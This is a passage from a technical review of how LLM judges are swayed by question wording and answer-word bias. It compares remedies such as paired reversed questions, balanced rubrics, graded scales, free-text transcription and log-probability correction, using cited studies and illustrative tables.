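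Hwang and colleagues propose stress-testing judges with paired prompts. The evaluator should also repeat each question unchanged, because some contradictions between paired answers may be random. Even then, the test shows only that wording matters and doesn't identify the cause.

### What to do with the contradictions

The evaluator still needs a verdict on the 60 responses. They could accept a response only if both replies favour it, abstain by leaving contradictory cases out of the score, or refer those cases to a person.

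To compare the rules, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 responses are good and 200 are bad, with these invented counts:

| | Judge accepts both times | Judge rejects both times | Yes-yes | No-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 740 | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Bad responses | 40 | 140 | 17 | 3 |

If the person is always right, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected | Responses without a verdict | Reported share correct |
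|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only "is this correct?" | 57 | 32 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Ask only "is this incorrect?" | 43 | 48 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Accept only if both replies favour it | 40 | 60 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Abstain | 40 | 20 | 60 | 83.0% |
| Refer to a person | 40 | 20 | 0 | 82.0% |

A rule that requires two favourable replies never accepts more responses, good or bad, than either question would alone. It makes the most mistakes overall in this example, but it could still be the best rule in reinforcement learning, where false acceptances usually do more damage than false rejections.

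Abstaining on responses with contradictory verdicts inflates the model's score, even though it looks accurate. Only two thirds of those responses are good, compared with 80% of all responses. An evaluator who abstains should report how many responses have no verdict. Referring the contradictory cases to humans avoids the inflation but requires 60 human judgments.

None of these rules changes the verdict on the 40 bad responses that the judge accepted both times. A consistently lenient judge would pass the audit, and all of its false acceptances would remain.

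If some labels are available, the evaluator can also measure each judge's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", and use the lower figure as the judge's score. Hasan and colleagues scored models this way on logic questions. A judge that always gives the same reply scores zero, whatever the mix of good and bad responses.

### Evidence from asking twice

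The best evidence from labelled data on judging twice comes from swapping the order of two responses, not reversing the question. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the probabilities. If JEV's confidence fell below a threshold fixed in advance, they sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra. Of 1,610 new pairs, 31% went to GPT-6. The combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

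Swapping the order of the responses changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and JEV's confidence was 0.9 or higher in only 3 of those. If reversing the question also rarely changes high-confidence verdicts, an evaluator could save money by asking the reversed question only when the judge's confidence is low, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on some tasks. When JEV checked 200 general responses for false claims with no reference text, it agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. Two GPT models did about as badly and were even more confident.

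Disagreement can also be used to select responses for training. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) combined several judges, gave more weight to the confident ones, and dropped responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. The resulting model scored 0.412 on a difficult science test, compared with 0.406 for the best model trained with a single judge. That gain is small, and the disagreements were between judges rather than between wordings.

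Another method also uses opposite statements, but works from the model's internal representations. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) adds "This is a true answer." to one copy of a solution and "This is a false answer." to another. It then trains a small network, without labels, to use the language model's representation of each statement to estimate whether the statement is valid. The model never has to output "yes" or "no", so a preference for either word is less likely to affect the result. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

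### Rewording and balancing rubric items

Han and Kim recommend writing requirements affirmatively where possible and checking negated or conditional items on several judges before using them. These steps address misread negation but not acquiescence, since every mistaken "yes" still raises the score.

Two common additions to the prompt help a little. In Han and Kim's experiment, giving the judges one example that satisfied each item and one that violated it raised agreement between them on negated items from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English. Asking for a rationale before the verdict raised agreement across all items from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English. The experiment had no human labels, so the judges may sometimes have agreed on the wrong verdict.

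The remedy for acquiescence is to balance the rubric, as survey designers balance a scale, with requirements in half of the items and faults in the other half. Suppose a response meets three of five requirements and has two of five faults. The judge wrongly credits one more requirement and wrongly reports one more fault:

| | Requirements marked met | Faults marked present | Favourable verdicts out of ten |
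|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marking | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Judge that says "yes" too often | 4 | 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The total is right, but two of the ten verdicts are wrong. This matters if someone uses the individual verdicts to decide what to fix, or if one of the two items concerns safety. The errors also don't cancel when the items have different weights. If the requirement is worth 1 point and the fault deducts 0.7, the score is 0.3 points too high.

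Real ratings can also have a lower average bias but larger individual errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the simple program TextBlob rated the sentiment of sentences with an average bias of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 for the LLM judges. TextBlob's errors on individual sentences were larger than the judges', but its average bias was small because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

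### Changing the answer options

An evaluator can replace "yes" and "no" with the verdicts by asking "is this answer correct or incorrect?". Like item-specific options in surveys, this gives the judge no proposition to agree with and removes any bias toward the word "yes". It does not fix leniency. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested chose between "valid" and "invalid" and still accepted most of the bad feedback.

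The named options must cover every case, but "cap" and "uncapped" did not in Braun's liability task. Letters can also cause problems, as they did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Li and colleagues put 48 questions to one judge, JEV, as a choice between two labels, as yes-or-no questions and as a two-level score. A consistent judge would give the same answer the same probability in every format, and its probabilities of answering yes to "is it A?" and "is it B?" would add up to one. JEV's answers sometimes disagreed across these equivalent formats, so error rates measured in one format may not apply to another.

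Balancing the order of the options, by printing each order in half of the prompts, is a narrower remedy because it cancels only a preference for position. In Huang's data, it would have reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" only from 91 points to 70.

*Autorubric* (2026), a software package for rubric-based judges, can shuffle the options automatically. It can also supply balanced examples, combine judges from different model families, and let a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Li and colleagues report that *Autorubric* found no combination of remedies that suited every judge.

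### Graded scales

A graded scale also removes "yes" and "no", and it lets an undecided judge, which wording sways most easily, give a middling mark.

Huang's graded ratings give some evidence that scales reduce the effect of wording. Across 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction, the models' stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the bias in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91. The comparison is loose, because the figures for ratings measure the spread over many wordings and the yes-or-no figure measures the difference between two.

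*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared ten LLM judges' ratings of sentiment and toxicity with human ratings, using four scales and three levels of prompt detail. Ratings on the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, were slightly closer to the human ratings than those on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the finer scales had an average bias of 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the other two, and an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55.

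The scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts that explained each score reduced this error. The best scale also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales but ranked eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale.

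*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed most closely with people on a 0–5 scale, but the best choice of scale is not settled. Testing whether scales reduce the effect of question polarity would require comparing "how toxic is this?" with "how harmless is this?" on each scale. An evaluator who needs a pass or a fail must still choose a cut-off, which can be too lenient or too strict.

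### Free text and a second model

Huang also tried removing the answer options. The model read a dilemma and two courses of action, then wrote in its own words what it would do. A second model, which did not have to judge the dilemma itself, recorded which course the answer favoured, or that it did not clearly commit to either.

The main risk is that the first model will hedge, but it rarely did. Transcribers from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer made a decision, not which one. Swapping the order of the transcriber's options, changing its labels or repeating its task never reversed a decision.

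Agreement between transcribers shows only that the answers were easy to read. To check the transcribed decisions for bias, Huang compared them with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, the same as for yes-or-no answers averaged over opposite questions.

A judge could likewise write an assessment of a response for a second model to turn into a verdict. This should help with answer-word preference and slips like Claude Haiku 4.5's on the closing summary. It wouldn't help if the judge missed an error or had low standards. Grading also differs from Huang's dilemmas, which offered two courses of action and had no right answer.

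One labelled test suggests that having a judge extract the answer and a program check it does not always help. Li and colleagues had judges grade 150 replies to multiple-choice questions, either directly against the right answer or by extracting the chosen option for a program to compare. JEV agreed with the labels on 91.3% of replies when grading directly and 86.0% when extracting, though the difference could be chance. GPT-4.1 mini agreed on 87.3% with both methods.

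### Correcting the probabilities

Bhatt and Ivanova's method in *RBCorr* leaves the question alone and corrects the model's preference for an answer word. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the method works with the logarithms of those probabilities:

1. Put the questions to the model and record the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each one.
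2. Choose about 100 questions for calibration, half with the right answer "yes" and half with "no".
3. Average the log-probability of "yes" over these questions, and do the same for "no".
4. On every other question, subtract each average from the log-probability of the same word, and take the word with the higher result.

For example, suppose the average log-probabilities are −1.6 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no", so the model generally favours "no". On a new question, the log-probabilities are −0.9 for "yes" and −0.6 for "no", so the model would answer "no". Subtracting the averages gives −0.9 + 1.6 = 0.7 for "yes" and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 for "no", so the corrected answer is "yes".

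*RBCorr* tested 12 open models. The table shows the results for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions, where half of the right answers were "yes". Bias is how far the model's share of "yes" replies is from 50%, in percentage points.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Original | 74.2% | 86.6% | 20.3 | 0.9 |
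| Arithmetic | Instruction-trained | 78.8% | 84.6% | 15.9 | 0.8 |
| Short stories | Original | 59.0% | 87.9% | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Short stories | Instruction-trained | 86.6% | 88.7% | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| Properties of things | Original | 79.0% | 87.0% | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Properties of things | Instruction-trained | 86.3% | 86.3% | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| One-sentence situations | Original | 65.9% | 72.5% | 30.5 | 1.8 |
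| One-sentence situations | Instruction-trained | 75.0% | 75.5% | 12.2 | 1.8 |

The correction nearly eliminated the bias in every row, but accuracy rose much less in the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to a working judge. This makes sense because the method changes the gap between "yes" and "no" by the same amount on every question, which moves the model's threshold without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

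The correction also rarely transferred to a new setting. *RBCorr* counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. The success rate was 10% for transfers to another model, 10% to another prompt format and 22% to another set of questions. An evaluator would probably need a new calibration set for each judge, prompt and kind of rubric item, and separate corrections for "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?"

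Older methods don't need labels. One estimates the bias by giving the model an empty question such as "N/A", and another by averaging over a batch of ordinary questions. On the short stories, the first raised the original model's accuracy by 11.8 points and the second by 26.5, compared with 28.9 for *RBCorr*. But batch averaging would be risky when most of the responses being judged are good, because it would treat a justified majority of "yes" replies as bias and push the judge towards "no".

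*RBCorr* did not test judges. Its method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating them by sampling many answers, but expect this to be less precise. The method may also do little for a judge that reasons before answering, since one answer may have nearly all the probability after the reasoning.

### Making the model consider the other wording

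*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model consider the opposite wording before settling on an answer. In four calls per question, the model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and revises its first answer.

The tests measured social bias in eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the models should answer "unknown" because the story doesn't give enough information. They gave more stereotyped answers to negatively worded questions than to other questions. *DeFrame* reduced this gap by 92% on average and the overall bias by 93%.

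The results were less impressive on 520 prompts that invited harmful answers about stereotypes. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B as the steps were added one by one:

| Method | Harmful answers | Gap between positive and negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.7% | 3.1 points |
| Revise the answer | 2.9% | 2.4 points |
| Write a guideline, then revise | 2.4% | 1.9 points |
| Full method, with the opposite wording | 1.7% | 1.7 points |

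Asking the model to revise its answer, without mentioning the other wording, accounted for more than half of the fall in harmful answers. The gap between wordings also narrowed, but proportionally less than the overall rate fell. Positively worded prompts produced about twice as many harmful answers as negatively worded ones before the correction and almost three times as many afterwards.

Lim and colleagues did not test the method on judges. A judge that sees both wordings in one conversation could easily repeat its first mistake, which would make it more consistent but not more accurate. An evaluator who tried the method would need to check the verdicts against labelled responses and run the paired test in separate conversations.

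### Tests on judges with known answers

Studies that use labelled data to test a remedy for question polarity in LLM judges are hard to find. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests two general remedies: warning a judge about a bias in advance and having it reconsider its verdict after a critique. It covers seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, the response listed first and professional formatting, but it does not cover question polarity. Hwang and colleagues' truthfulness items have known answers, so researchers could use them to compare the rules for handling contradictions without collecting new labels.

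*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested a different change of question on judges that checked AI agents' answers. The agents had relied on software tools with misleadingly worded output, such as a "no errors found" message from a tool that had checked only some of the files. Two judges marked each of 46 false answers based on such messages. Some prompts asked whether the answer was supported and others asked whether it was correct, with or without the missing facts.

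Changing the question alone did not reduce false acceptances. Adding the facts alone helped somewhat, and with both changes the judges rejected every false answer. The cases were selected, so the judges may not do as well on other errors. Still, a better question is unlikely to help a judge that lacks the facts to detect a mistake.
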